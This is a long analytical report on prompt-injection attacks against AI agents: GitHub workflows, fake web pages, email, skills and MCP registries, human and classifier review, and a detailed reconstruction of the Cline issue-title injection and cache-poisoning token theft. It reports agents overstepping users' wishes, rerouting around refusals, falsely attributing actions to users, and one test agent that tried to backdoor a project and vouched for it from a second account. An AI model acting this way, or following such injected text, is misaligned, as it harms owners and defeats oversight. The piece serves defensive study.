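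*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that traces whether a stranger's text can reach an agent's prompt, and whether the agent's answer can then reach a later script. The researchers ran it on 13,392 automated jobs from 10,792 projects. It flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities, of which they confirmed 496 as exploitable under their assumptions, or about one for every 27 jobs. They prioritized 187 previously unknown ones for reporting and received 26 replies from maintainers, who accepted or fixed 24.

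In one example, from OpenAI's Codex project, a job put the title and body of each new issue into a prompt, asked Codex to choose labels, and had a script apply whatever labels it returned. Any GitHub user could trigger the job. A wrong label does little harm, but if a script published software based on an agent's answer, an attacker could influence the release in the same way. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 ready-made components for such jobs and found that only 21 had an explicit control over who could trigger them.

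An attacker therefore needs permission to post, a way to start the agent and something valuable within the agent's reach. Removing any one of these can stop the attack. In one attack in *GitInject* (2026), a study of injection in working build systems, text in a pull request got Codex to reveal an access token. A routine setup step had saved the token to disk, which changing one setting would have prevented. For an agent that responds to issues, the study recommends accepting requests only from the project's members. Strangers could then still open issues but not start the agent. The attack on Cline's issue agent, which Willison (2026) summarised, was possible because any user could start the agent and their issue title went straight into the prompt.

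Projects also leave notes for their own agents in hidden comments. Nakibly and Babo found projects using these notes to claim tasks, hand over work and record progress. Anyone who can comment on a project can imitate such a note. In ten projects, they found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check. If an attacker forged one of these, the agent would believe that someone had already given permission, so the attacker would not have to persuade it to break a rule.

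### Web pages

An attacker can easily publish a web page, but getting an agent to visit it is difficult. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In the first, the attackers set up a site that posed as documentation for a Python package and filled it with search terms. An agent looking for that package, or for help with an installation error, could find the site in its search results.

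The site presented the error as a missing licence key and offered one for $3, payable by card or cryptocurrency. It repeated the offer in off-screen text and in structured data that search engines use to interpret pages. An agent with a payment tool might treat the fee as one more step in its programming task. People who opened the page also saw the payment options, so the site could defraud human developers. The attackers also had ten GitHub projects that linked to similar sites.

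Zscaler tested the page on an agent run with 26 models. The agent had browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, but no real money was involved. Four models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest attack success rate in the Gray Swan competition. The test measured whether a model would pay when nothing prevented it, but most owners do not give an agent unlimited spending power.

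The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. The fake site contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official site and rank it first. The attacker wanted only bad advice from the agent, so the attack could work on an agent with no payment tool. In Zscaler's test, access to the real site made more difference than the choice of model. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided.

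### Email and shared documents

An attacker needs only the owner's address to reach an agent by email. The agent reads the message when the owner asks for a summary of the inbox, or when a scheduled task sorts new mail. It can also read a document the attacker has shared, once that document is in a folder the agent searches. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts.

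The same article describes how Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail. The researchers sent an email with hidden instructions, and Manus identified them as malicious and told the user. But Salt Labs noticed that the agent had begun to carry out the instructions before a security mechanism interrupted it. The researchers then disguised the instructions as encoded program text. Manus decoded one version, ran it on a server and warned the user only afterwards.

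Salt Labs showed that an email could make Manus run a stranger's code, but the test code was a harmless statement and no one's mail was stolen. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the technique no longer works. The late warning might still have helped a user who was watching and could disconnect the account at once, but an owner who had left the agent to sort the inbox overnight would not have read it until morning.

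### Tools, skills and plugins

An attacker who runs a tool controls both its description and its results. A legitimate tool can also return malicious text if it fetches an email or issue that an attacker wrote.

Owners often find MCP servers through public lists, and attackers can add entries to those lists. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* reports a malicious entry in the official MCP Registry that advertised a tool for checking the security of cryptocurrency systems. The package it linked to was clean, so inspecting the package would not have revealed the problem. But a linked GitHub project contained malicious material belonging to Shai-Hulud, a worm that had already spread through npm. OX Security is the only source for this case.

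Agent skills spare attackers a step that email requires, which is getting the agent to treat text as instructions. A skill is already a set of instructions, and an owner who installs one has asked the agent to follow it. Once the skill is loaded, its instructions can include running a program, opening a file of passwords or sending data to an outside address. Invented skill names, like those Yuan and colleagues collected, are one way to get such a skill installed without advertising it.

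*Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats in the agent skill ecosystem, analysed 3,984 skills from major marketplaces and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, including programs for stealing credentials and opening backdoors. At least eight of the malicious skills were still available on ClawHub when the study came out. The study also found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills, or roughly 530. Most of these skills were not confirmed as malicious, and a critical problem can also be an honest mistake, such as careless handling of passwords.

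### How common real attacks are

Most published counts are of planted text. An owner loses money, data or control only if an agent also reads the text, follows it and takes an action that causes the loss. There is less evidence for each successive step.

The best count of planted text comes from Nakibly and Babo, who searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. The collection included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. Two language models screened the hidden text, and the researchers removed passages from projects' own templates and checked the rest by hand, which left 2,281 items. Of these, 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched. The researchers found four more attacks in over two million README files.

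Two thirds of the other hidden text was notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents. Another 374 items set the language or style of an AI reviewer's comments, and 345 were defensive, such as those keeping agents out of parts of a form meant for people. The rate of hidden text in new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million over the four months. But the coordination notes alone grew fivefold, so the increase is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common.

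Attackers choose their targets, so it is misleading to use the average rate, at which a project that received 10,000 items a year would meet one of these attacks about every 330 years. More than half of the 43 attacks targeted a maintainer's own agent for sorting issues, reviewing code or running builds, and about one in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had studied the project first. In July 2026, someone opened an issue on Google's Gemini CLI project that looked like an ordinary bug report. In a hidden part of the issue, the attacker addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by name, claimed that it was in a maintenance mode and told it to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

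The count is also a minimum. It leaves out attacks in visible text, such as issue titles like the one used against Cline. For comments, Nakibly and Babo relied on a public archive that by August 2026 held only about 2% of the issues their own collection recorded. A simpler search would have overcounted attacks. When they searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases, 123 candidates remained after some filtering, and 116 of those were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection.

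False alarms matter even more in OX Security's larger study, *Plug and Pray*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, between July and October 2026 the company analysed 542,207 software components from npm, the Python registry, MCP servers and agent skills. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description) in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills. Of the flagged skills, 44% contained instructions to send data out.

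These percentages are shares of the flagged components. The magazine doesn't give the number of components OX Security flagged or its rule for flagging them, so the percentages can't be converted into counts, even with the total of 542,207. The article also describes 82% of MCP servers as malicious in their first observed version, which must refer to flagged servers. Its figure of 67% running on the publisher's own machines could refer to flagged servers or to all MCP servers.

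HackerNoobTips, a security blog, describes another study, led by Yi Liu and Zhihao Chen, in which automated scanners flagged 4,287 of 98,380 agent skills. Tests of the skills' behavior confirmed only 157 as malicious, or one in 27 of those flagged. OX Security may have used a stricter rule for flagging components, but its percentages are still more useful for comparing attack methods than for estimating how many components are dangerous. Among the skills it flagged, 26% used injected instructions and none ran code at installation, whereas 16% of the MCP servers it flagged ran code at installation. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would therefore miss many of the suspicious skills.

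Security vendors are also the main source of evidence for attacks on the open web. Like Zscaler, Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports web-based injection outside laboratories in *Fooling AI Agents*. These companies see a lot of hostile traffic, so they are well placed to find attacks, but they also sell protection against them. Nakibly and Babo also work for a security vendor, Radware, but they have released their detection tool and all their findings, so others can check their count. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing injection tools to target AI agents. This is a sign of criminal interest but only weak evidence of successful attacks.

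There is much less evidence that planted text has hijacked agents in real use. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked once the researchers had removed the hidden comments. The replay is only an estimate of what the attacks could do and doesn't show what happened to the projects. The four models that Zscaler saw pay were also running in its own test. The Cline case is stronger evidence because an injection placed in an issue was part of a chain that led to an unauthorised software release.

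404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub projects while it investigated a breach. According to one group of researchers, hackers had planted malware that would collect people's credentials when they opened a project in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. Avoiding unfamiliar projects would not have protected users, because these files belonged to a trusted company. The extent of the breach was unclear, and the incident is hard to classify because malware that runs when a tool opens a folder may not need to influence a model at all.

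Evidence of financial loss is the weakest part of the record. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has a summary labelled as AI-generated that describes the two campaigns Zscaler reported as "resulting in financial losses". Zscaler's own report doesn't show this. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the fake licence page requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. Zscaler also writes of "measurable real-world impact", but bases this on its sandbox test, where no money was at risk. Some agents may still have paid. A $3 charge for a developer licence would look ordinary on a bill, so an owner who wasn't watching might never report it.

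## What changes when nobody reviews the agent's actions

An owner who never notices a $3 charge also never had the chance to refuse it. The argument that unattended agents are more dangerous rests on this lost chance, and it has three premises:

1. Injections sometimes get an agent to attempt a harmful action.
2. A person who reviews each action stops some of the harmful ones before they take effect.
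3. An unattended agent has no such reviewer.

If all three are true, the same injections do more harm when the agent is unattended. A simple formula gives the size of the difference:

expected harmful actions = attempts × success rate × (1 − share the reviewer stops)

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts against an owner's agents, and in 1% of them the agent tries to do what the attacker wants. The agents then attempt ten harmful actions. A careful reviewer who stops 90% of these lets one through, while a careless reviewer who stops 10% lets nine through. With no reviewer, all ten take effect. Removing the careful reviewer therefore multiplies the harm by ten, but removing the careless one adds only about 11%.

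The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, although an agent that works all night probably reads more hostile text than one that keeps stopping to ask. It also treats a refusal as final. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are built to look for another route after a person refuses a request, so a reviewer may have to refuse the same harm more than once. The Gray Swan success rates don't fit the formula exactly, because in most of those scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final message concealed it.

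Few people dispute that injections sometimes succeed, but it is much less certain how many of them reviewers stop. Tests of injection rarely measure this because they usually leave out the reviewer. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of injections that agents see on a screen, assumes that nobody is supervising the agent and acknowledges that a real user might see the malicious message and step in.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

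Published approval rates make reviewers look careless. Reviewers approved 97% of Claude Code prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of which come from attackers, and its owner refuses 300. Those 300 could include all ten attacks or none of them. A perfect reviewer would refuse only the ten attacks and approve 99.9% of requests, a higher rate than the average user's. To know how many attacks reviewers stop, we need the refusal rate among harmful requests, which we can't work out from the overall approval rate.

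Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The comparison gives this some support, but a user may reject a plan just because she prefers another design. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since the agents may have started making better requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against the opposite mistake of treating repeated approval as growing trust, when it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

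Even an attentive reviewer can only judge what the approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information. Prompts usually show a command rather than its effects, so a request to run a setup script looks the same whatever the script does. The developer in Hall and Engelbrecht's attack would have seen a request like that and had no obvious reason to refuse it. These reports can't show how often review prevented damage, because a user who refuses a bad command has no damage to report.

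### Whether people notice

In the most direct experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. At the testers' rate, between eight and nine of the ten harmful actions in the example above would take effect.

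The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. Some of the drop could also be due to differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

Putting 13.6% into the formula as a fact about injections would be a mistake. The testers' own files were not at risk, and an owner might be more careful. But the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would prefer an action that looks routine. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was preparing to make auto mode the default.

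A tired person seems to add little to a classifier. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a slower kind of review by giving 36 programmers six Python tasks each and a coding agent whose code was sometimes wrong. Participants readily noticed faults that made the visible checks fail. When faulty code passed the checks, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The planted defects weren't attacks, but an attacker would also want the agent's work to look finished and correct.

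A visible failure made participants more careful, but not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, though these numbers are small. Time spent was a better sign of careful review than confidence was. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

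Habituation may also build up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, and all four main agents received updates that year. If the agents' code improved, it was reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments.

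In the same data, these reviewers approved changes outright less than half the time, even in their latest reviews, which counts against the idea that people approve whatever an agent produces. However, they were reviewing finished changes to a shared project, which is a different task from answering a prompt in the middle of one's own work.

Reviewing an agent's finished work can stop a determined attempt to insert malicious code. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, an agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a stranger's project. The agent had wrongly connected the project with its exercise, and no attacker had hijacked it. A bystander read the proposed change and publicly warned that it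 was malicious. The agent denied this and vouched for the code from a second account, but the maintainer rejected the change.

So reviewers do stop some harmful actions. The share seems small when they answer a stream of prompts and larger when they have time to read and a reason to be suspicious. Asking them less often, perhaps only about irreversible actions, might keep them alert. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated this for an agent that makes payments, assuming that every prompt makes the next approval more likely. When the simulated system asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The exact figures depend on the assumed fatigue, but asking less often can help only if the remaining prompts cover the actions an attacker would want.

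### When a classifier decides

Many agents that run without a person watching now have an automated reviewer that checks their actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, which uses such a reviewer, on every plan when someone opens an interactive session in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement for OpenAI's Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI reports that Codex then stops for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the requests it receives. That rate is no stronger evidence of carelessness than the 97% approval rate for people.

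The formula also works for a classifier if the share it blocks replaces the share a person stops. Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

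*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to cancel old computing jobs without making clear which jobs. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked about 20% of the legitimate ones.

| What the classifier had to catch | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
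|---|---|---|
| Real cases of Claude overstepping (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements (Anthropic) | Not stated | 7% |
| Overreach after ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

The 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. Ji and colleagues made the decision hard by placing permitted and forbidden targets close together, and they did not test prompt injection. They warn against comparing their result directly with the 17%. Their result is still a warning about vague instructions, which an owner may well leave for an agent that will work overnight.

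Anthropic commissioned a separate test of injection from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review on and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. Auto-review therefore prevented about 69% of the attacks on Sol that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change these results.

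The zero for Claude is less informative about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without the extra safeguards, leaving the classifier almost nothing to stop. Willison, who has predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* warns that the product is no guarantee of security and can make mistakes, especially in adversarial situations.

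Among real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

On this evidence, an owner who approved everything by habit is probably safer letting a good classifier decide, even though the agent then runs unattended, but the same change may make an owner who read every command carefully less safe. The argument that losing human review increases risk is strongest for careful reviewers and for agents that run with no check at all.

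### What else a reviewer provides

When nobody reviews an agent's actions, its owner loses a person who could prevent attacks, notice trouble early, know where a claim came from and answer for a decision.

Logs can't prevent an attack, but they can help detect one if someone reads them in time. An owner who learns from the evening's log that a key was stolen can cancel it before the thief has used it much, but by the weekend it may be too late. Long runs make such delays more likely. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A classifier can raise an alarm sooner. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control back to a person, or stops the run if there is no one to ask. But an attack that the classifier mistakes for ordinary work triggers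 no alarm.

When nobody watches an agent work, it is harder to know where its claims came from. Suppose an agent reports that a supplier has changed its bank details. Someone who had watched the agent would know whether it found this in the company's records or in an email that arrived that morning. A log of everything the agent read preserves that information, but a person still has to trace the claim back to its source. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the text the agent has read. This protects the classifier from hostile text, but it also prevents it from distinguishing details the agent looked up from details it made up.

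Asking the agent who requested an action is not a reliable check. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated an attack that saved false information to the agent's memory. The attack succeeded under every form of approval tested because the agent claimed that the user had asked for the save, and the system allowed user-requested saves without an approval prompt. Once the information is in memory, the record of its source may be lost.

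A person who approves a payment can be asked why and held responsible for the decision. A log or classifier can't replace that person. A log often identifies only the owner's account, even if the owner didn't know about the action. A classifier can record a reason for its decision, but it faces no consequences if the reason is bad. The owner is still responsible for starting the agent, but that responsibility is broader and vaguer than responsibility for approving one payment. However, approval by a person who doesn't read the request gives the company someone to blame without making it safer.

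### An intruder that looks like normal work

Reading logs works best when an attack looks different from the agent's usual activity. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes an attack, tested by the security company Darktrace, that looked like usual activity. The attacker first had to compromise a developer's machine and steal the user's Claude credentials from it. The method used no flaw in Anthropic's platform, and Darktrace has not seen it outside the laboratory.

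Researchers ran Claude Code on a simulated company network with its approval prompts turned off and sent it nine jobs in plain English. The agent explored the network, found a working employee account and copied a 1 GB file out of the network. Both the instructions and the stolen data passed through the Anthropic service that Claude Code normally contacts, so the traffic looked like ordinary use of a coding agent.

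The owner's habit of reviewing commands would not have stopped this attack, because the intruder started the agent and chose its settings. The intruder also benefited from unattended agents now being common. An extra agent running at three in the morning is easy to overlook when scheduled agents run every night, but would be suspicious if the developer started every session by hand.

Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, recommends comparing an agent's actions with its normal behavior, including how much data it sends and receives. This should work well for an agent that labels new issues each evening, since a large upload would stand out. It is likely to work less well for a group of research agents whose tasks change every night, because almost any activity could be part of their job.

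## The attack on Cline's issue-handling agent, step by step

The makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs, used a second agent to give a first response to new issues on their GitHub project. That agent had no access to the credentials for publishing Cline, but it shared storage with a job that did. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan described in *Clinejection* (2026) how a stranger could get from the agent to that job by opening a single issue. Eight days later, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline.

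### From an issue title to a release

Cline's project has several build workflows, automated jobs that test, package or publish code. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added a workflow that started Claude Code whenever someone opened an issue. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and the agent could run commands, edit files and browse the web.

The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt. Khan tested the attack with a title containing an instruction to install a supposed helper tool before continuing. Installing a package can automatically run a script that comes with it, so the agent didn't have to write or see the attacker's code. The package's address also looked like part of Cline's own project, although the code could come from a stranger's copy of the project.

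The attacker's code would then run on a temporary machine that held little of value. The job could read the project and write to issues, and the only secret it could reach directly was Cline's key for Anthropic's models. Willison (2026) points out in *6th March 2026* that the job could not read the publishing secrets, which limited what an injection could do there. Someone who assessed that job alone might reasonably have thought it safe.

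An attacker could get beyond the agent's own workflow through the cache, where build jobs keep files they need repeatedly, such as downloaded packages. GitHub let any workflow on a project's main branch write to the same cache, even a workflow that had no use for it. Nobody could overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deleted the least recently used entries when the cache grew beyond 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then store altered ones in their place. Until November 2025, GitHub deleted excess entries only about once a day, so an attacker usually had to break in more than once and risked being noticed. GitHub then began deleting them immediately, so one run of the agent was enough.

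Cline published a test version every night at about 2 a.m. UTC. The job that did this loaded packages from the cache and held publishing tokens, credentials that let a program release software in a project's name. Code hidden in an altered package could run inside the job and copy the tokens.

These tokens could also publish ordinary releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and ordinary versions. On npm, where Cline distributes its command-line program, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions.

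### From the first report to the release

The dates below come from Khan and from Cline's own account, *Post-mortem*, by Saoud Rizwan (2026). The date of the 28 January issue comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, by Michael Bargury (2026), who recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-handling agent |
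| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan contacts a Cline developer and then the chief executive, and neither replies |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an injected title on Cline's project |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 7 February | Khan's last email gets him a ticket number and no other reply |
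| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every exposed token |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses Cline's npm token to publish version 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated, seven minutes after releasing a clean version |

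Khan's first report had gone unanswered for 27 days when the injected issue appeared and 39 days when he published. Cline later told him its response time had been unacceptable.

The release could still have been prevented after 9 February. Cline replaced its tokens for the two extension marketplaces, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. According to Rizwan, staff checked their work on npm's page of tokens for the organisation, which showed no active tokens and did not list the exposed one. When Khan passed on the anonymous sender's warning, Cline replied that it had audited every release since December and users needed to do nothing. The audit found no unauthorised releases up to that point, but it could not show whether a thief still had a working token. Cline now tests whether old credentials still work instead of relying on a dashboard.

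### What the altered package did

The program in version 2.3.0 was byte-for-byte identical to the one in the previous release. The only changes were the version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected, and Cline reports that nobody took any user data.

Security companies disagreed about how dangerous this was. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (StepSecurity, 2026), Sai Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service with broad access to the machine, which could give an attacker a lasting foothold. In *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Endor Labs, 2026), Henrik Plate wrote that the altered package neither installed nor started that service. Plate's assessment fits this incident better, because Likhith describes what OpenClaw does once someone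 has set it up. A reader commenting on LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) adds that OpenClaw does nothing useful without access to a language model, which the package did not appear to supply. But the same added instruction could have installed a password-stealing program.

StepSecurity estimates that there were about 4,000 downloads in roughly eight hours. This is plausible, since Plate counts 418,545 downloads of Cline's npm package in the 30 days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. But automated build jobs also download packages, so the count doesn't support the headline's figure of "4,000 developer machines". Some of the downloads did lead to installations, since Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (The Hacker News, 2026).

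### What is known about the attacker

Khan reproduced only the first step, in which an issue title gets the agent to run code. He tested it on a copy of Cline's repository with his own Anthropic key, not on the real project, and did not take the project's tokens. The agent ran his test code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant in the Gray Swan competition. It probably complied partly because installing a missing tool is a normal part of a coding agent's work, and Khan could choose the wording that worked.

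Writing for Cline, Rizwan confirms the conditions that made the attack possible: any user could start the agent, the agent could run commands, and it shared a cache with the nightly release job. He also confirms that the person who published 2.3.0 used the exposed npm token. But he writes only that an attacker "could" use the cache to steal the token, and he never says that Cline traced the theft. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

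The circumstantial evidence for Khan's route is strong. Three days after the injected issue, the nightly jobs began to fail in a way that Khan recognised from his own open-source tool for demonstrating cache attacks. A week after those failures, someone claimed to have the tokens. Khan calls the issue agent the most obvious way in, but says the intruder might have found another.

Much less is known about who carried out the attack. The attacker opened the issue from an account whose name resembled that of GitHub's automation service, then closed the issue after about five minutes and changed its title to "user error". A maintainer who looked at the list the next morning would have seen nothing odd. The injected title closely followed tests that Khan had left visible in a public repository, which explains how the attacker could use his method before he published it. Khan has denied that the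 account was his. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes a later statement in which he says that someone else found his tests and used them to obtain the credentials.

Bargury's published summary attributes both the theft and the release of 2.3.0 to this account with high confidence. But his working notes, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), give only low confidence that the account's owner published 2.3.0, because no direct evidence connects the owner to the release. The notes also leave open whether a third person had obtained the tokens.

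Bargury thinks the evidence fits a research demonstration better than a malicious campaign. The package installed legitimate software and left Cline's program unchanged. The same account had also recently probed a test repository, which Bargury says the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. SafeDep also considers the release a proof of concept, and Plate considers it closer to a prank than a serious attack.

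The attack was deliberate, whatever its motive. The harmless package is good evidence that whoever published it was not trying to steal from Cline's users that day. The New Relic connection is weaker evidence, because BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* links another account that probed a New Relic test repository to a later attack campaign. A researcher could also have proved that the token worked without installing software on strangers' machines.

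### Which changes would have broken the chain

The attack as Khan described it needed every link to hold, so one well-placed change could have stopped it. The table compares four candidates.

| Link | Human reviewer | Narrower tools | Separate cache | Separate credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue starts the agent | Yes, if a maintainer had to start each run | No | No | No |
| The title gets the agent to run code | Possibly | Yes, if the agent could not run commands | No | No |
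| The code alters the shared cache | Unlikely | No, because the code is already running | Yes | No |
| The nightly job loads the altered files and exposes its tokens | Unlikely | No | Yes | Partly, because the tokens would be worth less |
| A stolen token publishes an ordinary release | Only if npm had enforced the review | No | No | Yes |

Cline told Khan that maintainers had to approve ordinary releases. That approval was part of Cline's own release process, and anyone with the npm token could publish without it. The registry's records show that a user account published 2.3.0 directly, whereas earlier releases had come from Cline's automated workflow.

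Human review before the agent started would have been more useful. *GitInject* recommends letting only project members start the agent in a similar Cline workflow. This would have given a maintainer a chance to read the issue title first, but Cline would have lost much of the benefit of an agent that responds to strangers immediately. Asking a maintainer to approve each command is less promising, because the approval request would have shown the installation of a package that seemed to come from Cline itself, and most of Anthropic's testers approved even plainly dangerous commands.

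Narrower tools would have been the least disruptive fix for Cline. An agent that sorts issues needs to read files and post replies, and Khan recommends allowing little more than that. A hijacked agent could still have posted a misleading reply, but it could not have installed the attacker's package, even if the model had followed the instructions injected into the issue title every time.

With a separate cache, the attacker would have got no further than the temporary machine and Cline's Anthropic key. Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, which Khan says adds a few minutes to each build. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that workflows can no longer write to the main branch's cache if the events that start them are open to people without write permission. By that description, a job started by a stranger's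 issue could read the cache but not poison it.

To prevent a stolen nightly token from being used for ordinary releases, Cline would have needed a separate publisher and a separate package name for its nightly versions. A separate token alone would not have been enough, because the marketplaces and npm would have accepted it for ordinary releases too. With a separate publisher and package name, a thief could still have released a malicious nightly version, but only to people who had chosen to install nightly versions.

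Cline's fix was to stop using long-lived npm tokens. npm now accepts Cline's releases only with short-lived credentials tied to a particular workflow run. Cline had already been using short-lived credentials, but Plate found that it had apparently not disabled the old tokens. If it had, a token stolen around the end of January would have been useless on 17 February. The release also lacked the usual signed record of origin, which helped StepSecurity flag it 14 minutes after it appeared, nearly eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

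Short-lived credentials do not stop an attacker who is already inside the release process. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an attack in May on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The attacker poisoned a cache, took credentials from a running job's memory and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. npm accepted them because they came through TanStack's legitimate arrangement for publishing with short-lived credentials.

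### Was this ordinary build-system insecurity?

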